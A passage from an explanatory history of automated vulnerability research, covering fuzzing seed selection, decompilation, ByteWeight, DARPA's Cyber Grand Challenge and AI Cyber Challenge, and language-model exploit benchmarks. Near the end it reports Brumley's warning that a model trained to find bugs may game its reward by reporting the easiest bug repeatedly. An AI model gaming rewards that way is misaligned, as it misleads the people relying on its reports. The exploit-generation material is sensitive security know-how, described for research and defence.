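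Seed selection carried over to AFL better than scheduling did. In one test, Herrera and colleagues fuzzed readelf, a utility that inspects Linux program files. AFLFast reached less than 1% of the code when it started from a generic text file and about 38% when it started from one valid program file. AFL++, AFL's successor, reached about 60% when it started from 366 files chosen from more than 100,000.

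Their main experiment took over 33 CPU-years, with thirty 18-hour trials for each combination of program and starting set. Reduced collections did better than single files, empty files or the full collection, but the choice of reduction tool made little difference. Empty files still led to 41 bugs and were the fastest starting point, or tied for it, for 21 of them, though they were also the most likely to miss a bug.

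Seed collections grow again during fuzzing because every discovery adds a seed. AFL++ computes a reduced set as it runs, but Xie and colleagues found that it made more than 98% of its choices without using this set on FuzzBench, Google's collection of test programs. The set-cover method that Rebert and colleagues tested would be too slow to repeat so often, and it would keep choosing nearly the same files. RandSet draws a different random cover each time. On a group of standalone programs, its covers averaged 4% of the full collection, and AFL++ reached 16.6% more code with RandSet than without it. On FuzzBench the gain was only 3.6%.

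### A common description of fuzzing

By the late 2010s GitHub hosted more than a thousand public repositories related to fuzzing, whose developers often used different terms for the same thing. Shrinking an input that causes a crash is called "test case minimization" in AFL and "test case reduction" in another fuzzer, funfuzz. BFF's similar-sounding "crash minimization" means making the crashing input differ from the original seed in as few bits as possible.

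*The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) is a survey that tried to organize research on fuzzing. Three of its seven authors came from Brumley's circle: Cha, Woo and Schwartz, who was by then at the Software Engineering Institute. The survey defines fuzzing as running a program on inputs drawn from a range that extends beyond what the program expects. The inputs need not be random. A crash is only one possible sign that a run broke a security rule, and the survey calls any program that checks for such violations a "bug oracle".

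The survey's general algorithm takes a set of configurations and a time limit and returns the bugs it finds. In Woo's experiments, a configuration was a program and a seed. The algorithm calls one function at the start and five more in a loop.

| Function | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocess | Prepares the program and the configurations | Reducing 100,000 pictures to a small covering set |
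| Schedule | Picks a configuration for this round | Choosing the pair with odds based on bugs per hour |
| InputGen | Produces test inputs | Flipping random bits in a seed |
| InputEval | Runs the program and applies the bug oracle | Checking for a crash |
| ConfUpdate | Revises the set of configurations | Keeping a file that reached new code |
| Continue | Decides whether to go on | Stopping when no unexplored paths remain |

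Almost any fuzzer fits this algorithm, partly because the algorithm allows a function to do nothing. In Radamsa, for example, the function that revises configurations does nothing. So the algorithm is more useful for describing fuzzers and comparing their parts than for predicting which will find more bugs.

The survey also classifies fuzzers by how much information they collect about a program. Black-box fuzzers observe only its inputs and outputs. White-box fuzzers analyze its internal workings, usually with symbolic execution. Grey-box fuzzers collect partial information, such as coverage, trading precision for speed. AFL is one of the survey's model examples of grey-box fuzzing, but the earlier EFS had already combined coverage from each run with an evolutionary algorithm to generate new tests.

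### Rebuilding what the compiler removed

A fuzzer can work without understanding a program's code. Other checks, such as proving that a program never breaks a rule, work much better when the analyst can see the variables, types, functions and loops that compilation removes. Earlier binary analyses reasoned directly about low-level code, which became slow on larger programs. In the 2014 thesis, Schwartz proposed rebuilding the missing structure first and then analyzing the result, an approach called abstraction recovery.

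In machine code, a loop that adds up ten numbers becomes a test, a jump that leaves the loop when the test fails, the addition, and a jump back to the test. A decompiler can recognize this pattern and write it as a "while" loop, though the programmer may have written a "for" loop, since both can produce the same machine code. If the loop has a second exit in the middle, it no longer fits the pattern. The decompiler can always fall back on "goto", an instruction to jump elsewhere, which preserves the program's behavior but gives the next tool little more structure than the binary had.

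Types must be inferred in a similar way. An instruction that loads four bytes looks the same whether they hold a number or a memory address. If the program later uses those bytes as the location to read from, they must be an address. Otherwise, their type may remain unclear.

Schwartz built a decompiler, Phoenix (unrelated to Microsoft's platform of the same name), to recover C code for automatic analysis. Accuracy matters more for this purpose than for human readers, who may spot a badly translated loop. An automatic checker would analyze the wrong program and report the result as if it were right.

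In the thesis experiments, recovering C code first improved the scalability of tasks such as verification and buffer overflow detection 17-fold on average. Schwartz applied the same idea to return-oriented programming, an attack that strings together short pieces of code already in a program. Classifying those pieces by what they do made it 99 times faster to generate such attacks automatically.

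According to the thesis, this approach does not suit problems that depend on low-level details. The buffer overflows that AEG exploited were one example, since their effect depended on the compiled program's memory layout.

### Learning where functions begin

A decompiler normally works on one function at a time, so it has to find where each function starts. Many functions open with the same few instructions, which save a register and reserve space in memory. But compilers often omit or rearrange these instructions to make programs faster. They may also merge one function into another or split a function into pieces.

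Rosenblum, Zhu and colleagues had already applied machine learning to this problem in *Learning to Analyze Binary Computer Code* (2008), which trained a model on examples to recognize where functions start. Their co-author Barton Miller, of the University of Wisconsin, had coined the word "fuzz" with colleagues in 1990.

*BYTEWEIGHT* (Bao, Burket and colleagues, 2014) used a simpler model, a tree of byte or instruction sequences, each with a weight. The weight is the fraction of the sequence's occurrences in the training binaries that begin a function. Suppose "push rbp" occurs 1,000 times and begins a function 800 times. Its weight is 0.8. If it begins a function in 752 of the 760 cases where "mov rbp, rsp" follows, the longer sequence has a weight of 0.99. If it begins a function in only 40 of the 200 cases where "push rbx" follows, that sequence has a weight of 0.2.

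In a new binary, ByteWeight finds the longest sequence in the tree that matches the code at a given position and accepts the position as a function start if that sequence's weight is high enough. It would therefore reject "push rbp; push rbx" in this example, even though the first instruction alone looks like a function start. It also replaces specific numbers and jump targets with general symbols so that functions that differ only in the addresses they use still match.

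ByteWeight misidentified 43,992 functions in the group's tests, while IDA, a widely used commercial disassembler, misidentified 459,247. That is roughly a tenfold reduction.

Later work casts doubt on how far this result generalizes. In *Revisiting Function Identification with Machine Learning*, Koo, Park and Kim examined ByteWeight's test data, which came from 129 GNU utilities. After they applied nearly the same replacement of numbers and jump targets to the 64-bit versions built with one compiler, only 12.1% of about 146,000 functions were unique. Much of the duplication came from coreutils, whose roughly 100 small programs share a library with 776 functions. Other matches were coincidental. For example, a function that stores a line number in one program becomes identical, after the replacement, to a function that stores a yes-or-no setting in another.

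ByteWeight's evaluation split the programs into ten groups, trained on nine and tested on the tenth. This normally prevents a model from scoring well by memorizing its training data, but here the training and test sets shared functions. In one test group, 91.4% of the functions also appeared in the training set. Koo and colleagues disputed what the published figures show, not the figures themselves. Real programs also share library code, so recognizing familiar functions has some practical value, but these tests are weak evidence of how well ByteWeight handles unfamiliar ones.

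Later research reused the ByteWeight data set. In 2015 Shin, Song and Moazzezi at Berkeley replaced ByteWeight's tree with a neural network in *Recognizing Functions in Binaries with Neural Networks*. In 2017 Wang, Wang and Wu combined learning with symbolic execution in *Semantics-Aware Machine Learning for Function Recognition in Binary Code*, so the model could use what the instructions do as well as how they look. According to Koo and colleagues, every later method they reviewed except Nucleus used the ByteWeight data. That is good evidence of influence, but it also means that much of the reported progress depends on the same repetitive programs.

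Koo and colleagues then compared five tools on 152 binaries built from 20 larger programs and libraries. No tool was best throughout, and they found no firm basis for calling machine learning better than IDA or Ghidra, a free disassembler with hand-written rules. The scoring was also uncertain. In one binary, the official list of functions omitted 13,380 that Ghidra could locate from data the program keeps for handling errors. Counting these as correct would raise Ghidra's score from 96 to 98 out of 100.

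## From the laboratory to competitions, companies and AI systems

In most of the group's experiments, people chose the tools, started them and decided what to do with the results. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) wanted machines to do all of this. From 2014 to 2016, it ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between cyber reasoning systems, which find, demonstrate and patch vulnerabilities without human help.

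The Carnegie Mellon researchers entered the contest through ForAllSecure, a company they had started in 2012. Bugcrowd (2025), the security firm that later bought ForAllSecure, names Brumley and Avgerinos as the founders. In a retrospective for ForAllSecure, Brumley also counted Rebert as a co-founder, and Google Research credits Rebert with leading the team that created the contest system. The system kept the name of the 2012 prototype, Mayhem.

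### The Cyber Grand Challenge

More than 100 groups registered for DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas in August 2016. Brumley (2018) explained the rules in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*. DARPA sent binaries to the seven systems, which had no connection to the outside world. Each system looked for flaws, wrote exploits and sent back patched programs. It earned points for exploits that worked against its opponents' programs and for patches that withstood attack, and it lost points if a patch broke the program or slowed it down.

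DARPA also gave each team's patched programs to its rivals, who could look for a way around a patch or copy it. The contest ran for 95 rounds, so the systems had to keep deciding whether a patch would prevent more losses than it caused. Suppose a patch lowers a program's score by 10% in every round, and a successful attack lowers it by 50%. The patch improves the total score only if attacks would otherwise succeed in more than one round in five. Mayhem's designers thought that if a patch added more than 5% overhead, it might be better to leave the buggy original running.

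Mayhem translated the binaries with BAP and ran fuzzing and symbolic execution together, passing inputs between them. Fuzzing made the final discovery for 67% of Mayhem's bugs and symbolic execution for 33%. Brumley pointed out that the symbolic engine had often led the fuzzer to the right place, so the split understates its contribution, though it's not clear by how much.

Mayhem defended each binary with general protections, whether or not it had found a bug there. When it found one, it also inserted safety checks around the faulty code. It replayed automatically generated test cases on each patched version to check whether the program still worked and how much it had slowed down, then chose which version to deploy.

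Mayhem won by a small margin, and ForAllSecure received the $2 million prize. *How Shall We Play a Game?* (Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2017) lists 270,042 points for the winner, 262,036 for the runner-up and 236,248 for the last team. Other teams had reached similar designs. Mechanical Phish, built by the third-placed team Shellphish, also used symbolic execution to get a fuzzer past difficult tests, according to *Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques* (Brooks, 2017).

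Mayhem then played against 14 human teams in the annual hacking contest at the DEF CON conference, and came last. It scored 72,047 points, close behind the next team's 73,368 but far below the winners' 113,555. The winners were Carnegie Mellon's hacking team, which Brumley mentored. On two of the three days, Mayhem was ahead of some human teams.

The Cyber Grand Challenge could not show how well such systems would do on ordinary software. The organizers wrote the programs for the contest and ran them on DECREE, an operating system designed for it. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper by the winners of a later DARPA contest, describes the programs as simplified and the computer architecture as contrived. This setting gave every team the same conditions, but it probably also spared them much of the work of imitating a real operating system, a weakness of earlier symbolic engines.

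### ForAllSecure as a business

The company's best-documented result on real software came soon afterwards. ForAllSecure's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software* describes how an engineer ran Mayhem for about 60 hours on one workstation to test objdump, a standard tool for inspecting binaries. The post lists 12 bugs with public identification numbers, of which three corrupted memory, eight could reveal memory contents and one only caused a crash. Other people had already fuzzed the code heavily. The engineer waited for fixes before searching again to avoid counting one mistake several times, which makes the count more trustworthy than the earlier totals from Debian. But there was no 60-hour run with a fuzzer alone, so it's hard to say how much the symbolic engine added.

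Brumley put aside Mayhem's offensive abilities to turn it into a product, according to Packet Storm's *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs For The Pentagon*. It went on sale in 2019. SiliconANGLE's *Bugcrowd acquires AI security startup Mayhem* (2025) lists Cloudflare, Roblox and Rivian among Mayhem's customers, along with government agencies that used it on weapon systems. It reports that the startup raised $38 million from investors, while CyberScoop's *Bugcrowd acquires Mayhem Security to advance AI-powered security testing* reports at least $36 million.

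The company later renamed itself Mayhem Security. On 4 November 2025, Bugcrowd, which pays outside hackers to find flaws in its customers' systems, announced its purchase of the company. Neither side disclosed the price. All 11 employees moved to Bugcrowd, where Brumley became chief AI and science officer. Avgerinos is now at the University of Athens.

Eleven employees is a small number for a company that had raised that much, but it is hard to judge how well the business did without the price or any revenue figures. Bugcrowd also claimed in its announcement that Mayhem finds and fixes flaws in programming interfaces with "100% accuracy". This is best read as marketing, because Bugcrowd cited no test to support the figure and no general bug finder can guarantee that it has missed nothing.

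Mayhem Security had also begun selling reinforcement learning environments to developers of language models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task repeatedly, and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. Bugcrowd, in a one-line description, says agents learn to "run, break, and pass tests in real software". It doesn't name the buyers or report whether their models improved.

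### Disclose, patch or attack

Tiffany Bao's doctoral work dealt with the decisions that follow the discovery of a software flaw. She told Tkacik (2018), in *Overcoming the Human Bottleneck with Autonomy*, that automatic bug finding and patching existed but "we don't have automatic strategy yet". A government that finds a flaw in widely used software can disclose it so that everyone can patch it, or keep it secret and use it against others. Disclosure protects its rivals' computers as well as its own.

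Brumley gave a simple version of the problem in ForAllSecure's *Game Theory*. Blue has 10 computers and Red has three, all running the same flawed program, and a player scores one point for each enemy computer it breaks into. Red can gain 10 points by attacking and lose at most three, so Red attacks. Blue can gain only three and lose 10, so Blue should disclose the flaw and patch, provided it can finish patching before Red attacks.

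A victim who records an attack can send the same exploit back, which Brumley calls a ricochet, and this risk lowers the value of attacking. Let *q* be the chance of a ricochet, and suppose that it hits every computer the attacker has. An attack by Blue is then worth 3 − 10*q*, which is negative once *q* passes 30%. An attack by Red is worth 10 − 3*q*, which stays positive even if Blue copies every exploit. So ricochets deter only the player with more to lose. If Blue could also hit a Red ally that has 10 computers, the value for Red would fall to 10 − 13*q*, and Red would also be deterred once *q* passed about 77%.

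Bao and colleagues added time and uncertainty. In each round, a player who knows of the flaw can attack, patch or stockpile it. A patch also reveals the flaw to the opponent, who can work out an exploit from it, as Brumley and Song had shown in 2008, though this takes some number of rounds. Neither player knows whether the other has found the flaw, so each estimates the probability *b* that the other has. If the opponent has a chance *p* of finding it in each round, the estimate rises after each round from *b* to 1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *p*). Starting from zero with *p* at 10%, it reaches 19% after two rounds and 65% after ten. The algorithm then computes a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

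Moore and colleagues had concluded from an earlier model, which allowed each player only one choice, that at least one player should always attack. Bao and colleagues found a case in which both should patch. In that case, one player could gain two points a round by attacking but lose 20, and the opponent copied 90% of attacks. Both players could also patch their computers well before anyone could build an exploit from the patch. Both players attacked when Bao and colleagues removed ricochets from the model. When they made one player patch half as fast, the other attacked. In a different case, the best plan was to disclose the flaw and attack two rounds later, while the opponent was still patching.

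These results depend on strong assumptions. The model assumes that both players are rational and know each other's skills, that neither bluffs, and that one player's gain is always the other's loss. It also assumes that disclosing a flaw always comes with a patch and earns no goodwill. Brumley acknowledged that the model probably leaves out many real-world factors. It seems more useful for showing that "always attack" and "always disclose" can both be wrong than for deciding what a government should do.

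Bao and colleagues also replayed the Cyber Grand Challenge, replacing Shellphish's strategy of attacking and patching immediately with their own. Shellphish's score rose from 254,452 to 268,543, which would have earned the team second place and another $250,000. But the replay kept the other teams' moves unchanged, and real opponents might have responded to the new strategy. The US National Security Agency gave the paper its annual award for scientific work on cybersecurity, according to Arizona State University's *ASU professors' work honored in NSA's sixth annual competition* (2019).

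A similar replay in Bao's thesis was less favorable to the group. Shellphish had used ByteWeight to find where functions begin, but would still have finished third without it. Brumley concluded that the existing commercial tool was good enough for the contest and that the effort would have been better spent on fuzzing.

Since 2025 Bao has had a five-year award from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) for SE-bot, a system meant to guide symbolic execution as an expert would. Experts know from experience which paths to skip when an engine gets stuck. Bao collected examples of such decisions to train a model, according to Arizona State University's *Researcher creates AI-powered tools to outsmart hackers*. One version of SE-bot will react to slowdowns and another will try to predict them. The NSF abstract lists path prioritization and partial execution among the remedies SE-bot will apply.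 AEG and Mayhem tackled much the same problems with fixed rules.

### Finding bugs or preventing them

Rebert moved to Google and came to doubt that better bug finding would be enough. Many of the bugs that AEG and Mayhem exploited violated memory safety, the guarantee that a program reads and writes only the memory it is entitled to. C and C++ leave this to the programmer, but languages such as Rust, Go and Java enforce it through checks before the program runs, while it runs, or both.

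Rebert and Kern (2024), in *Secure by Design*, reported that memory errors cause about 70% of severe vulnerabilities in large C and C++ programs. In their example, attackers were the first to find a serious flaw in software for WebP images. Fuzzers had run 97.55% of the code in the relevant file and still missed it. Fuzzers can miss bugs in code they have run because running a line does not test it with every value. A fuzzer may execute an instruction that reads entry *i* of a table a million times without ever trying an *i* beyond the table's end.

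Fixing bugs was also difficult. Google's fuzzer for the Linux kernel had found more than 5,000 bugs, and hundreds were open at any time. By contrast, nobody had found a memory safety vulnerability in Android 13's 1.5 million lines of Rust. Rebert and Kern wanted Google to write new code in memory-safe languages. But they expected that a large-scale rewrite of its hundreds of millions of lines of C++ would "likely remain impractical", so the old code would need extra protection.

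Two articles from 2025, summarized by Google Research, followed this plan. One, co-written with Jeff Vander Stoep, argued that writing only new code in safe languages improves security dramatically and that new memory safety vulnerabilities should increasingly count as a deliberate choice. The other described adding safety checks to the standard C++ library across Google.

By April 2026 AI had made Rebert more open to rewriting existing code. His slides for *Memory Safety at Scale* (2026) give "2060?" as a possible end date for the transition, then "2035?" if AI translation speeds up the work. Part of the improvement would come without any rewriting, because old flaws are gradually found. If half the remaining flaws were found every three years and programmers added no new ones, an eighth would be left after nine years.

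The slides describe two possible futures. In one, AI progress levels off and most open-source C and C++ stays as it is. Special processors could then prevent reads and writes beyond the end of a buffer, but programs that use memory after releasing it would still take a lot of resources to protect. In the other, AI rewrites most software, but some operating system code, firmware and JavaScript engines still need unsafe operations. The slides give the dates with question marks and no supporting calculation, so the dates are better used to compare the two futures than as forecasts.

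Translation had already reached demanding software by then. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Willison, 2026) describes how Andreas Kling used two coding agents to move parts of a browser's JavaScript engine to Rust. Kling decided what to translate, and the engine had an extensive set of tests. Speed may be a problem for some programs. The automatic translator presented in *Cpp2Rust* (Popescu and Gouveia, 2026) made one compression program only 2% slower but another six times slower.

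There is still a good case for testing. Rebert and Kern themselves called bug finding essential, since it also catches errors that memory-safe languages don't prevent. One fuzzer had found more than 150 bugs in cryptographic libraries by checking whether the results were correct. A translated program also needs tests to check whether it still does what the original did. Wallach (2026) noted that after years of gradual rewriting, memory safety vulnerabilities in Android were substantially fewer "but still present".

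In his 2018 article, by contrast, Brumley argued that anyone should be able to check software, not only its developers. A hospital cannot rewrite the software in a device it buys, as Google can rewrite its own C++, but it could test the binary or pay somebody to. The disagreement is therefore mostly about where effort should go first. For code that an organization controls, Rebert's argument seems stronger, because one change of language can prevent thousands of bugs that a tester would have to find one at a time.

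### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025 and used the source code of real open-source projects in C and Java. Competitors could use large language models, and patches earned more than proofs that a flaw existed. The organizers planted 63 flaws for the final. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reported that they patched 11 of the 12 in Java and none of the six in C.

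The teams found 37% of the planted flaws in the semifinal and 86% in the final a year later. Changes in the rules and the programs may account for some of the rise.

Older methods stayed in use. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) examined the code of all seven finalists and found that every one ran several fuzzers in parallel. Six used language models to produce seeds, usually by having the model write a short program that generated them. Five had also collected seed files before the contest, and so faced the problem of choosing among seeds that Rebert and Cha had studied in 2014. Only the winner, Team Atlanta, combined fuzzing with symbolic execution as Mayhem had. Five systems had agents that asked a language model to construct a crashing input directly, and these systems also passed the model's attempts to a fuzzer.

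Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points against 219.4 for the runner-up, Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues attributed most of the gap to systems that broke down, so the win does not show that symbolic execution made the difference. One project needed about a terabyte of disk space and probably crashed the systems of two leading competitors.

The links to Brumley's group are weak. Tyler Nighswander co-wrote *The Mayhem Cyber Reasoning System* with Avgerinos, Brumley and colleagues (2018), and a person of the same name appears for the third-placed team, Theori, in DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025). This is very likely the same person, though neither source confirms this. Bao helps lead the fifth-placed team, Shellphish, at Arizona State University, but may not have worked on its contest system. Team Atlanta included people from KAIST, where Cha teaches, but DARPA's announcement does not name them.

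### Language models and the members' views

Brumley and Seunghyun Lee have since created ExploitBench, which tests how well language models can exploit 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. V8 is a much harder target than QuickJS, which Heelan's agents had attacked. According to a 2026 speaker profile of Brumley, the benchmark checks for 16 abilities, such as reading and writing memory at will, escaping the browser's protections and running the attacker's code. Because the vulnerabilities are already known, a high score would not show that a model can find new ones.

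Bugcrowd now sells its own agent, which uses other companies' AI models to test websites and programming interfaces. SiliconANGLE's *Bugcrowd launches Savant Pathseeker for continuous agentic pentesting* (2026) quotes the firm's chief technology officer, Braden Russell, saying that human researchers find previously unknown vulnerabilities that AI "simply can't find". That is too sweeping, since AI systems found 18 real flaws in DARPA's contest. Bugcrowd also has a financial interest in the claim because it makes money from human researchers.

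Bao sees AI mainly as a way to help developers who are not security specialists. "We're not trying to replace people," Bao told Arizona State University, but Bao also hoped that a machine would one day choose paths better than human experts.

Brumley has said he is concerned about how to check a model's work. He wants a program to run each exploit and verify the result, instead of having another model assess it. He also warns that a model trained to find one bug per program may learn to report the easiest one repeatedly. He proposes asking for many bugs and scoring both precision, the share of reports that are right, and recall, the share of the bugs that the model found. If a program has 10 known bugs and a model submits eight reports, six of them correct and distinct, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. Brumley decides which reports are distinct by comparing the chains of function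 calls at each crash, a method with the same weakness as MergePoint's bug count.
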